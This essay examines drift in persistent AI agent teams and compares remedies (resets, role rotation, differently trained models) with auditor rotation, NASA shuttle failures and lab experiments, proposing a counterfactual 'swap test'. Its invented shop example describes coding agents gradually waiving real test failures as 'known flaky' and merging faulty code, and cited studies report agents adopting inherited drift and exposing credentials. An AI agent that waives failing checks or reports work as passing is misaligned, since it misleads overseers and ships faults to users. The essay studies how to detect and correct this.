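# Resets, role rotation and differently trained models as remedies for drift in teams of AI agents

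## How teams of AI agents drift and why fresh eyes might help

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as reading files and running commands, using the results to decide what to do next. Companies and researchers now run agents in teams, sometimes for months. A team that works that long can end up doing things its own rules forbid, although nobody decided to change the rules. This gradual departure from the original standard is called drift. Human organizations have the same problem, and they counter it partly by bringing in people who weren't there as it developed, such as new staff, staff from another department or outside reviewers. For agents, the nearest equivalents are restarting them, moving them between jobs or bringing in a model that somebody else trained. How well these remedies work depends on how the new agent differs from the old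 one and where the bad habit is stored.

### Instances, context and the shared record

A model is a trained AI system, and its weights are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Each running copy of a model, called an instance, has its own context, which is the text it has in view: its instructions, the history of its work so far and whatever it has read. Ten instances of one model working on the same project have separate contexts but share one set of weights. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists only three things that distinguish one agent from another. These are the context, the model and the scaffolding, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools and prompts.

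Osmani's *Long-running Agents* points out that even a context window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fills up, and performance gets worse well before the limit. So a long project passes through many instances, which Osmani, borrowing an image from Anthropic, compares to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Continuity has to come from the shared record, meaning everything durable that the team members read and write, such as instruction files, memory stores, code, tests, tickets and message boards. A persistent agent team is a group of agents that keep working on shared tasks over many sessions and share a record of this kind.

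In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. Every session began in a fresh container with no context, so agents relied on README files and progress notes from earlier sessions. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product at OpenAI for which agents wrote every line over five months, including the tests and the configuration that runs them. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich writes as an outside observer of the AI Village, which has given agents a common goal, memory files and a group chat for more than a year.

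In some coding tools, a person writes the project instructions and the agent only reads them. In others, the model itself writes lasting instructions, which the software loads into the prompts of later sessions, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of such tools' source code. This memory is useful because coding agents without it lose a project's conventions between sessions and repeat known mistakes, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) documents. But it also means that a hasty judgement by one instance can become an instruction to later ones.

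It is hard to say how often deployed teams drift, because most of the numbers come from simulations. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses simulation to project a 42% fall in task success, but that figure covers degradation in general rather than weaker adherence to rules. *Emergence World* (2026) measured rule-breaking more directly, running agents for weeks in simulated worlds and counting violations such as theft and arson. Claude agents committed no violations when they were only with other Claude agents, and a few (a rate of 0.04%) in a world shared with other models. The rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3% to 4.2% when they were mixed with other models. These shifts are small, but they suggest that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, a pattern the study calls "normative drift".

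### Normalization of deviance

The best-known account of such a slide among people is sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing its crew, because the rubber O-rings in a booster joint failed to seal. NASA had been seeing O-ring damage for years. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she expected to find misconduct but found in the archives that the supposed rule violations complied with NASA's rules. Even waivers were signed and recorded documents that allowed an exception after an extra review. When a flight came back with damage, engineers first treated it as a signal of danger, then analysed it and redefined it as an acceptable risk. The next successful mission turned that decision into a precedent. As this sequence repeated, the amount of damage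 that counted as acceptable grew. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable. She attributes it to a combination of three things: accumulated precedents, a "culture of production" that made compromises between cost, schedule and safety ordinary, and "structural secrecy" that kept overseers from seeing how serious the problem was. Overseers depended on the project groups for their information, and thick packages of engineering charts had shrunk to two pages by the time they reached the top review.

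Others have since applied the idea to AI, though mostly to AI companies. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that developers of frontier models may be normalizing risk as NASA did, and presents this as a conceptual argument that still needs empirical work. A team of agents differs at least in that many of its precedents are stored in files, where anyone can read and count them.

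### An invented example: the waived test

A hypothetical team of coding agents maintains the software of an online shop. Lopopolo's project shows that this setting is realistic. The team has a rule that no agent may merge code (add a change to the main version) while a test fails.

One night the payment test fails. The agent at work reruns it on the same code, and it passes. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) defines a flaky test as one that both passes and fails on the same version of the code, so this test is flaky. The agent merges its change and writes in a shared file, "Payment test: known flaky, waived." This is defensible. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes an automatic repair agent at Google that also skips failures of known flaky tests. There, however, the label only means that the agent attempts no repair, and it does not let any code through.

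A week later the refund test fails. A different instance finds the note, reasons that refunds run through the same payment code, and waives the failure "as with the payment test". The next waiver cites that one. By the third month agents have stopped rerunning the test, and some of the failures they waive come from real faults, so a few customers get their refunds twice. The rule is still at the top of the instruction file. Each waiver is recorded with a reason, and an agent that reads the entries in order will find that each goes only slightly further than the last.

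This example measures drift as the share of real test failures that the team waives. If faults in the code cause 20 failures in the first month and the team waives one of them, the figure is 5%. If it waives nine of 20 in the third month, the figure is 45%. Counting waivers would mislead, because a growing set of tests may produce more flaky failures, and waiving those need not be drift. Deciding which failures are real is difficult. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* argues that a test's code often lacks the information to settle whether the test is flaky, and that it is better to ask whether a particular failure was flaky. A test known to be flaky can still fail because the code is broken. Somebody therefore has to investigate failures one at a time, at least in a sample.

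### Four places where the norm can sit

By the third month the team has a working norm, roughly "a failure that resembles an old one may pass". That norm may be in the context of the running instances, the shared record, the weights, the task and its environment, or several of these at once. Finding out which requires separate tests.

An instance that has been running all week may have forty waivers in its context, several of them its own. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of goal drift in single agents, found some drift in every agent it evaluated and linked it to a growing tendency to match patterns as the context lengthened. Newer agents hold up better by themselves. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put recent ones in charge of a fictional hedge fund, with instructions to maximize profit, and they mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when they were given the context of weaker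 agents that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift and failed to correct course. This is probably the best argument for fresh eyes in agents, since the same models behaved well without the bad history. It also means that a successor may drift if it inherits its predecessor's context.

The shared record holds the norm if a newcomer who read the waiver file, or anything copied from it, would adopt the same practice. Recorded decisions can have a very strong effect. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested this in a small repository with two interchangeable login modules, only one of which the team had approved, and nothing in the code showed which. Fresh sessions repeated the mistake of choosing the wrong module every time unless they had a note from the earlier session, in which case they never did. This held for both a frontier model and a small one. The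 note was useful here, but there is no obvious reason why fresh sessions would follow a note saying "known flaky, waived" any less reliably.

The record also includes code, and agents write less secure code when the related code already in the project is insecure, according to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). The effect grows with the number of insecure examples. The experiments covered only a single implementation step, so the paper is extrapolating, though plausibly, when it suggests that each copied flaw becomes a template for the next contributor until the least careful one has set the standard for all. In the shop's case, this would mean that deleting the waiver file leaves behind the changes that went in under the waivers.

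This norm is less likely to be stored in the model's weights, which normally stay fixed while a team works. Three months of waivers don't change them unless the developer trains the model further on the team's own logs. The weights can, however, hold a readiness to go along with such a norm. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case where the record and the weights act together. The scaffolding presents the project's instruction file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output, and training has taught the model to rank instructions above tool output. Agents therefore followed an outdated file in most of their choices. Across 40 projects, adding one sentence saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation led them to follow the code in nine out of ten choices. The shop's team might want to be careful with that sentence,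 because its old file contains the right rule and its newer practice is wrong.

Finally, the task or environment may reward the shortcut, which is the agents' version of Vaughan's culture of production. Suppose the software that hands out work in the shop's team counts merged changes. A waiver takes one line of text and a repair takes hours, so an agent that had never seen a waiver might well invent the practice again. Carlini's experience also suggests that the environment matters. He writes that the automatic check on the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. When new features kept breaking old ones late in the project, he responded with an automated test pipeline and stricter enforcement.

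### What each remedy touches

A reset ends an instance and starts a new one with an empty context, usually giving it a handover note from the old one. Role rotation moves agents between jobs, such as from worker to reviewer. A differently trained model has weights from another training process, usually another developer's. Correcting the record means editing the files themselves.

| Remedy | Context | Shared record | Weights | Task or environment |
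| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reset | Empties it, apart from the handover note | No change | No change | No change |
| Role rotation | Adds new instructions; the old history stays unless the agent also resets | No change | No change | Changes whatever rewards differ between the jobs |
| Differently trained model | Starts empty | No change | Different weights in the jobs it takes over | No change |
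| Correcting the record | Running instances keep what they have already read | Changes it | No change | No change |

In the shop, a reset clears forty waivers from an instance's context, but its successor may have them back within minutes if its first instruction is to read the shared file. An outside model reads the same file. Correcting the file helps every future reader, but an instance that read the old version this morning will keep citing it until someone resets that instance too. If the scheduler keeps rewarding agents for the number of merges, only rotation changes an agent's incentive, and only when the new role rewards something else.

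### New employees and new instances

When a company hires a tester, she brings schooling, work experience and perhaps the memory of a disaster that began with an ignored test, none of which she shares with her new colleagues. A new instance of the same model has the same weights as its predecessor. It has no memory of the drift, which is some help, but given the same evidence it would quite likely have granted the first waiver too.

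In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents on the same model came online at the same moment to build a game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic describes agents as "low variance" and concludes that a bad decision by one is likely to be a bad decision by many. It expects more variety in real deployments, where contexts differ and the agents do not all run on one company's models.

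With people, the difference is a matter of degree. A NASA manager told Vaughan that managers and engineers there thought alike because they had all trained as engineers, and she considers this shared training part of the reason both groups agreed that the O-rings were an acceptable risk. A newcomer who notices a problem doesn't always help, either. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that a newcomer may object, then go along after hearing the reasoning and learning that "this is the way we do it here."

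Agents seem prone to the same thing. *Reading the Room* (2026) placed newcomer agents in a debating community where following a local norm gave access to the group's shared reasoning. The newcomers copied unnecessary behaviours along with the useful norm, and kept doing so even under explicit penalties. Those that followed the norm better also copied more of the unnecessary behaviours. The set-up gave them a strong incentive to fit in, which a reviewer may not have. Still, the result suggests that reading order matters for the shop's team. A new instance that examines the failing test before opening the waiver file has only the rule to go by, because it hasn't yet seen the file's forty precedents.

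## What rotation and outside review do in human organizations

Most of the evidence on bringing in new human reviewers comes from auditing, where an outside firm checks a company's accounts. Laws in the United States and Europe require auditors to give up a client after a set number of years, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so researchers can compare thousands of accounts from before and after a change. The gains they find are smaller and less consistent than the argument for new reviewers would suggest, and changing auditors also has drawbacks.

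### The rules for auditors

In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, requires the lead partner on a company's audit and the partner who reviews it to step down after five years. Partners are the senior members of an audit firm who take responsibility for its work on a client. The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, wrote the detailed rules and described them as a balance between a "fresh look" and continuity. The US rules let the firm keep the client, while the European Union requires the firm to leave too.

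| Who must leave | Longest stay | Time away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US: lead partner and reviewing partner | 5 years | 5 years |
| US: other partners with a major part in the audit | 7 years | 2 years |
| EU: key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU: the audit firm | 10 years (some countries allow 20 after a public tender, or 24 with two auditors) | 4 years |

Both regulators worry about auditors getting too close to the client. The SEC exempted technical experts at an audit firm's national office from rotation because they don't routinely deal with the client or build a relationship with it. The EU calls the danger the "familiarity threat", and its rules are written to prevent evasion. During the four years a firm must stay away, no other member of its network of audit firms within the EU may take the client. If two audit firms merge, CEAOB's *Duration of the audit engagement* (2019),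 guidance from Europe's audit regulators, counts the years from the original engagement, even if the merged firm has a new name.

Both sets of rules also make rotation less abrupt. An American partner can spend two years in another role on the same audit before leading it for five, and European firms have to replace their senior staff gradually.

### Audit quality before and after a change

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the US audit regulator on 3,852 changes of lead partner between 2008 and 2014, 62% of which were forced by the five-year limit on a partner's tenure. They looked for signs of poor auditing, including restatements (corrections to published accounts) and large accruals. Accruals are the gap between reported profit and the cash that came in, and a large gap can mean that managers have made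 profit look better than it was. On average, audit quality didn't fall over a partner's five years, and there was little sign that it rose when a new partner took over. The sample was large enough to detect a trend in accruals as small as 0.07% of a client's assets per year.

Companies did, however, announce more restatements in the first two years after a rotation, as one would expect if new partners were finding errors that their predecessors had let through. A much smaller study, reported by CPA Practice Advisor (2020), suggests that rotation may also have a downside. It examined 171 changes of partner that happened only because of the rule, and found no material improvement afterwards and some evidence that misstatements were more likely in the new partner's first year or years. Those would be new errors, whereas the restatement announcements concern old ones. Gipper and colleagues, with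 far more cases, saw no such rise in new errors, so the downside is less certain than the small study alone suggests.

The American averages don't show that rotation does nothing, because every partner in the data worked under the five-year limit. The data can't show how a partner would perform in a fifteenth year with the same client. Five years may be too short for a partner's judgement to go stale, which would leave a successor little to correct. Gipper and colleagues consider this explanation plausible.

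The results from China are more favourable. Lennox, Wu and Zhang's *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* uses records of audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. These are a more direct measure than accruals because they count errors that somebody caught. Mandatory rotation was associated with better audits, as auditors made more adjustments in the outgoing partner's last year and the incoming partner's first.

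One reason rotation might work better in China is that the US has other ways of keeping auditors careful, such as frequent lawsuits and strict inspections. Consistent with this, a 2012 study by Firth and colleagues found a benefit from forced partner rotation in Chinese regions with weak legal institutions. But who replaces whom also matters. An article from CUHK Business School in Hong Kong reports that close connections between incoming and outgoing auditors in China raise doubts about rotation there.

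Replacing the whole audit firm is a bigger step, and Italy has the longest record of it. A 1975 law limited audit firms to nine years with a company, divided into three-year terms. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years, and concluded that the Italian experience doesn't support the rule. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2013) found a similar pattern in Italian listed companies between 1985 and 2004. Auditors were most cautious in their last term, when they made companies recognize losses sooner.

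The two papers explain this differently. The critics of the rule conclude that new auditors do worse because they don't know the client. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta had predicted the late improvement because a firm in its last term can't win reappointment and so has less reason to please the client. If they are right, the rule causes the improvement. Both explanations could be true. Both papers compare years within a limited tenure, so neither shows how an Italian auditor would behave without a limit.

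Changing the audit firm seems to change what the auditors look at. European auditors have to list the "key audit matters" to which they gave most attention. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, compared these lists across 6,103 company-years in 29 countries and found that they changed considerably with a new firm but only a little with a new partner. This is evidence that new firms look at different things, but not necessarily that their audits are better. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* measured earnings quality in a system that requires both kinds of rotation. Earnings quality improved with a new partner, and a new firm brought no further improvement.

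These findings are not fully consistent, and more papers may not do much to reconcile them. Florio's *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* covers 128 empirical studies, and the debate continues. The evidence seems to show that forced rotation sometimes improves audits, that the average effect is small where other controls are strong, and that the first years after a change of auditor carry a risk.

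### The cost of lost knowledge

New auditors have to learn the client's business. In Italy, incoming firms worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year and charged 16% less, so they earned roughly 28% less per hour when they knew the client least. They later made up the discount with higher fees. In the United States, when a new partner from the same firm takes over an audit, hours also rise and fees also fall in the first year, but by less.

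More hours don't always make up for what the newcomer lacks. Italy's stock-market regulator rarely suspends audit partners for irregular work (1.42% over 13 years), but Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta report that 58% of the cases concern auditors in the first of their three terms. Most companies keep their auditor for all three terms (nine years), so an even spread would put about a third of the cases in the first.

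Very short stays also seem to be bad. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (Mazza, Azzali and colleagues, 2026) studied partners who can expect only a short time with a client because the rotation rules for partners and for firms overlap, and found lower audit quality among their clients. The paper's reasons include too little checking by the next partner and too little transfer of tacit knowledge from the previous one. Tacit knowledge is what people learn on the job but don't write down, such as which of a client's warehouses is the one where stock tends to be counted carelessly.

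Audit firms try to reduce the loss through overlap. At large American clients, the incoming partner often "shadows" the outgoing one, sometimes starting two years before the change. Gipper and colleagues saw this in the timesheets, where total partner hours at these clients rose in the last year before a change while the lead partner's hours fell. The new lead partner then needed no significant increase in hours on taking over.

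Shadowing might weaken the fresh look, though. Someone who spends a year beside the outgoing partner learns where the records are, but also which problems that partner has decided not to worry about. The studies here don't separate the two kinds of learning. Anyone designing a handover has to think about both, because the same conversation can pass on useful facts and bad habits.

### Abbink's bribery experiment

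In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) asked whether rotating staff would reduce bribery enough to justify the cost. The German government had just told its ministries to rotate staff in sensitive posts. Abbink tested rotation in a laboratory because people hide corruption, which makes field data on it poor.

Students played a game for money in pairs, one as a firm and the other as a public official, although the instructions used neutral words and never mentioned bribes. The firm could offer the official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency. If the official accepted, the experimenter tripled the amount. There was then a 0.3% chance that both players lost everything and had to stop, which represented getting caught. Finally, the official made either an honest choice, which gave each player 36 talers, or a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the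 16 other people in the room.

Suppose the firm offers 6 talers and the official returns the favour. The firm pays the bribe and a fee of 2, and ends with 48. The official receives 18 on top of 30, which also makes 48. Together they gain 24 talers and cost everyone else 48. But the official would end with 54 by taking the bribe and deciding honestly, so a firm that expects this shouldn't offer anything. Within a single round, bribery therefore depends on trust. A continuing relationship helps sustain it because the firm can stop paying an official who cheats.

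In an earlier experiment, the same pairs had stayed together for all 30 rounds. Abbink instead matched firms and officials afresh in every round and didn't tell them whom they were playing with. The average offer fell 44%, from 2.93 to 1.65 talers. Officials made the harmful decision in 14.3% of rounds, down from 43.3%, partly because firms offered less, but also because officials were less likely to return the favour when they received a bribe.

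Later experiments support the result, though who changes their behaviour varies. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when they played with strangers. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*. In that experiment, rotation didn't reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

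Abbink's result is much larger than anything in the audit studies, and I think the design explains why.

The game removes the relationship completely, whereas a new audit partner still comes from the same firm and meets the same managers. The game also leaves out the costs of rotation, as Abbink points out. Players learned nothing about what other pairs were doing, so bribery could not become the custom of the whole office. Rotation therefore only had to break up private arrangements between two people. If everybody in an office accepted a practice, an official who moved to another desk would encounter it there too.

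### Four reasons a newcomer might do better

People who recommend fresh eyes usually have several effects in mind. These are worth separating because a change of staff may produce one without the others.

A newcomer has no past decisions to defend. A partner who approved a doubtful figure last year has to admit a mistake to reject it this year. Restatements become more likely after American rotations, and also when the lead partner and another senior team member arrive together, and both findings are consistent with this explanation. Replacing only the lead partner changes less than it seems to, because the median lead partner accounts for only 4.5% of the hours in an audit, and much of the remaining work may stay with people who were there last year.

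A newcomer also has no relationship with the person whose work is under review. Abbink isolated this effect, and the rules on time away protect it. It matters most where the two sides can do each other favours, and less where people let something pass because they believe it is fine, as the people Vaughan studied at NASA did.

A new partner from the same firm has had the same training and usually keeps the firm's existing audit strategy and tools, which may be why the key audit matters hardly change after a partner rotation. A new firm brings its own methods. Gipper and colleagues found that after a change of firm, auditors were more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's internal controls, but inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit. Companies that change auditors voluntarily may already be in trouble, which could explain some of both effects.

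Finally, rotation can improve the work of the person about to leave, because a partner who knows that a colleague will soon go through the files has a reason to tidy them. The extra adjustments in the last year before audit partners in China rotated are the clearest sign of this, because no newcomer had yet taken charge. The caution of Italian auditors in their last term may be another sign. The effect depends on the departing person still caring about their reputation after the handover, and on the successor actually reviewing the work.

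### Norms that survive a change of people

In two classic experiments, researchers replaced a group's members one at a time to test whether its odd habits would disappear once all the original members had left.

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published a study based on an optical illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room appears to move. People asked to judge the distance have little to go on except the estimates they hear from others. Jacobs and Campbell filled their first groups mostly with accomplices who called out greatly exaggerated distances, and the real participants went along. The experimenters then replaced the accomplices with new participants, and later replaced those participants with others.

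After the last accomplice had gone, people who had never met any of them kept giving inflated estimates and passing them on for several more rounds of replacement. But the estimates shrank a little with each newcomer and eventually returned to normal. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary tradition forever, because each new member pulls it slightly towards what people would judge by themselves. A tradition that lasts must have some other value to its members.

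Karl Weick and David Gilfillan followed this up in 1971 by asking which arbitrary traditions last. They taught groups a strategy for a task that members had to solve together, and again replaced the members over many generations. Groups that started with a simple strategy that worked passed it on faithfully, while those that started with a more complicated one soon dropped it.

These experiments give reason to worry that newcomers would not end the online shop's habit of waiving failed tests. Newcomers would probably drop a laborious and pointless ritual over time, but waiving a failed test is easy and appears to work nearly every time. They are more likely to drop the rule it replaces, which is to investigate every failure, because newcomers tend to drop complicated traditions. The accomplices in the 1961 study also left the room, which let the influence of their exaggerated estimates fade,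 whereas a waiver file keeps the team's first waivers in front of every later member.

On 1 February 2003, 17 years after the Challenger disaster, NASA's shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published a report with a chapter on the parallels with Challenger. The board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the earlier accident and that the same problems had returned: too little concern about departures from expected performance, a silent safety programme and pressure to keep to the schedule.

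Many of the people had changed in the meantime, and so had the faulty part. The board warned against the usual response to an accident, repairing the technical fault and replacing or retraining whoever was responsible, because people then believe they have solved the problem. NASA's new managers worked under much the same budget and schedule pressures as the old ones. We can't tell from this case how much of the failure came from inherited habits and how much from those pressures producing the same habits again. The practical lesson is similar either way, because replacing staff would not by itself remove the habits or the pressures.

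### How newcomers stop asking questions

A newcomer's surprise doesn't last long. In *Normalization of deviance*, Luu relays the programmer Julia Evans's account of how it fades in software companies. A new employee is shocked by some practice, and the existing staff say they know about it and are concerned too. The new employee gradually gets used to it and gives the next shocked recruit the same answer.

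In this story, the reply "We know" is enough to stop the newcomer from objecting. It implies that competent people have already noticed the problem and decided to live with it, so asking again would only be annoying. Nobody defends the practice, unlike in the case where a newcomer gives in to a good argument. Luu's evidence is anecdotal, so it can't show how often this happens or how long it takes, but it does describe a step that the audit statistics don't capture.

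One of Luu's examples resembles the shop's payment test. Many companies mark such tests with a small piece of software called "flaky". Luu asked several people from three companies what it did, and they all guessed that it ran the test several times and reported a failure if any run failed. In practice, companies use it to report a pass if any run passes. A recruit who sees the label on a hundred tests has little reason to look up what it means, and the name suggests that somebody has already dealt with the problem.

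Newcomers with strong prior experience may resist bad practices for longer. Luu describes engineers who arrive from companies with good safety practices, are appalled, try to change things, and leave when they get nowhere. If this is common, the people who remain are the ones who could get used to the bad practices, so a company might hire many outsiders and still not change.

Such recruits lack the power that auditors have. An auditor can refuse to approve the accounts, and the client can't dismiss the objection by explaining that this is how things work here. Luu's examples of successful change also mostly involve some kind of force. Telling programmers to follow a better practice helps a bit, and enforcing it in code review helps a lot. Microsoft took security seriously only after several disastrous failures, and even then people inside the company fiercely resisted the change.

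If recruits' surprise fades within weeks, an organization that wants to use it has to record it early. A manager could ask recruits to write down everything that seems odd before anyone explains it, and send the list to someone outside the team. Some of the oddities will turn out to have good reasons, but the list is still useful because someone can then check the explanations.

### When rotation worked

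None of these studies tested all the conditions for successful rotation together, and some of the following rest on one or two results. They are the conditions that a plan to rotate people, or anything that imitates it, should try to meet:

- **The change breaks the tie that caused the problem.** Abbink's officials behaved better because they couldn't count on meeting the same firm again. A successor with close links to the predecessor offers less.
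- **Enough of the team changes.** Signs of a fresh look were clearer in the US when several senior people or the whole firm changed than when one partner did.
- **Other checks are weak, or there is something to find.** Forced partner rotation helped in parts of China with weak legal institutions, and did little on average in the closely supervised American market.
- **The newcomer has time to learn.** The first years are the risky ones, and someone has to pay for the additional hours.
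- **The newcomer can act on what they see.** A reviewer who can withhold approval doesn't depend on persuading people who stopped noticing the problem long ago.
- **The pressure behind the old practice changes as well.** At NASA it didn't, and the practice came back under new people.

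## Finding where a drifted norm is kept

Restarting the shop's agents would throw away what they have learned about the project, and cleaning up the shared record could take someone days. The team can first try both on copies to see which would lower the waiver rate.

Reading the logs isn't enough to find where a drifted norm is kept, because an agent that waives a failure and cites the waiver file might have waived it without the file. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript what caused a failure and what merely accompanied it. They ask researchers who attribute a failure to an agent's history to restore the agent to an earlier point, change only the history it sees, and let it continue.

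### The swap test

The team collects a fixed set of cases, say 200 past test failures that came from real faults in the code. It runs every case in four set-ups. The instance is either the old one or a fresh one of the same model, and the shared record is either the current one or the original, as it stood before the first waiver. The team then counts the share of failures that each set-up waives. Some invented results:

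| | Current record | Original record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old instance | 40% | 15% |
| Fresh instance | 35% | 5% |

Replacing the instance alone lowers the rate only from 40% to 35%, so a reset by itself would be nearly useless in this shop. Restoring the record alone lowers the rate to 15%, and doing both lowers it to 5%.

The two separate gains add up to only 30 points, because a reset gains 5 points while the waiver file is in place and 10 once the file is removed. A team that tried a reset first and gave up on resets after seeing little change would therefore underestimate what one could add after the file is removed.

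The 5% in the last cell is the rate that remains when neither the instance nor the record carries the new norm. If it were 30% instead, neither remedy would help much, and the cause would probably lie in the weights or the task. Two more runs in that cell can help show which. In one, a differently trained model takes the cases. In the other, the original model takes them again, but the scheduler no longer counts merged changes. If only the change of model lowers the rate, the cause is more likely to be the weights, and if only the change of scheduler does, it is more likely to be the task. A high rate from both models doesn't rule out the weights, because two models can share a tendency to let failures through.

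### What the old instance remembers

The old instance still has the waiver file in its context after the team removes the file, so the cell that combines the old instance with the original record still contains much of the current record. The 15% reflects both habits from the instance's own decisions and text from the file, so the test understates how much the record contributes and overstates how much comes from the instance's own experience.

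To separate the two, the team could delete the passages that came from the waiver file from a copy of the old instance's history, leaving the instance's own work. If the rate then fell from 15% to 7%, the waiver-file text would account for most of the gap between the old and fresh instances.

Pasting the old transcript into a fresh instance as a document may change the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues that presented identical wrong claims either as the model's own reasoning or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The rate of explicit corrections was 23 to 93 points higher when the claims were attributed to one of those other sources. A pasted transcript might therefore make the old instance look more critical than it is.

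Where a drifted norm is kept matters mainly to a team that hopes to correct its files and keep its instances running, since a reset clears the habits and the remembered text together. *Inherited Goal Drift* reports an experiment close to this situation. The researchers had each model trade for profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its main instructions to require low emissions and left its history in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before. For some models, correcting the instructions of a running instance may change very little.

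### Choosing the cases and the record

Comparing this month's waiver rate with last month's is much easier than a swap test, but any difference may be due to a change in the work. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from an Enron employee's mailbox, dating from the period before the company collapsed. Violations such as leaks of private information piled up over the months as the agent's memory grew, but they also piled up for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive.

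The researchers therefore saved the agent's memory at regular intervals and ran the same test inputs against each saved copy, and again with no memory. The copies were read-only so that one test couldn't affect the next. The shop needs read-only copies too, or its test runs will add new waivers to the file.

With the inputs fixed, violations caused by memory usually became more frequent as memory grew. In two simulated offices, they reached roughly 30% to 50% of inputs for designs that searched far back in memory, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that favoured recent entries. These figures count the cases that memory made worse without subtracting those it made better. A team choosing a remedy needs the net figure, because a useful record also prevents mistakes.

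In a second experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave coding assistants a stored note that described an unsafe workflow, then surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes. The assistants exposed passwords or other credentials more often as the amount of harmless text increased, in all seven combinations of model and software. None of the assistants flagged the problem. The researchers suggest that the added text dilutes attention to safety instructions and makes talk of credentials seem routine.

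This complicates the choice of an original record for the shop. A three-month-old copy lacks the waivers, but it also lacks everything else the team has written since, some of which the agents need. If the rate falls, the team can't tell whether the missing waivers or the shorter record caused the drop. Testing a third version, the current record with only the waivers removed, would help distinguish the two causes.

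The code is part of the record too. ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, gives agents a series of bugs to fix in one project. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the benchmark reset the code to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. Restoring the shop's files but keeping code that was added under the waivers would also create a combination that never existed in practice, with faults whose explanation is gone. The test is worth running once with the current code and, if the cases still make sense there, once with the old code.

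Testing four set-ups with several versions of the record takes a lot of compute if every run is a whole task. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a less compute-intensive way to find faults in what an agent sees. It keeps every earlier step fixed, changes the visible text at one decision, and samples the model's next action repeatedly. Complete reruns are also harder to interpret, because they can diverge for unrelated reasons. The shop could stop each run when the test fails and record whether the agent investigates or waives. This method would miss any agent that starts to investigate and gives up an hour later, so a few complete runs are still useful.

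If the test suggests that the norm is kept in the record, the next step is to find the entries responsible. Removing entries one at a time can fail when several have the same effect. In experiments reported in *MeClear* (2026), this approach left 40.5% of failures uncorrected because it missed redundant faults. The paper's own method, which estimates the effect of entries in combination and checks the result before removing any, left 14.8% uncorrected. An agent would learn roughly the same lesson from each of the shop's forty waivers, so it is better to start by removing them in groups, since deleting any one would probably change nothing.

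### Distance or imitation

If the old instance contributes to the drift, it may be losing track of its original instructions, which are now far back in its context, or it may be copying what it has done before. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), the early study that found some drift in every agent it tested, tried to separate these explanations.

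Its agents managed a share portfolio for a fictional fund. Their main goal was to keep emissions low, but their instructions told them to pursue profit first, temporarily, and then return to the main goal. The researchers ran each version with 20 random seeds and measured how much less an agent invested in shares that suited its main goal after the profit phase than in a run without that phase. An agent that put 80% of its budget into such shares without the profit phase and 60% after it got a drift score of 0.2. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase.

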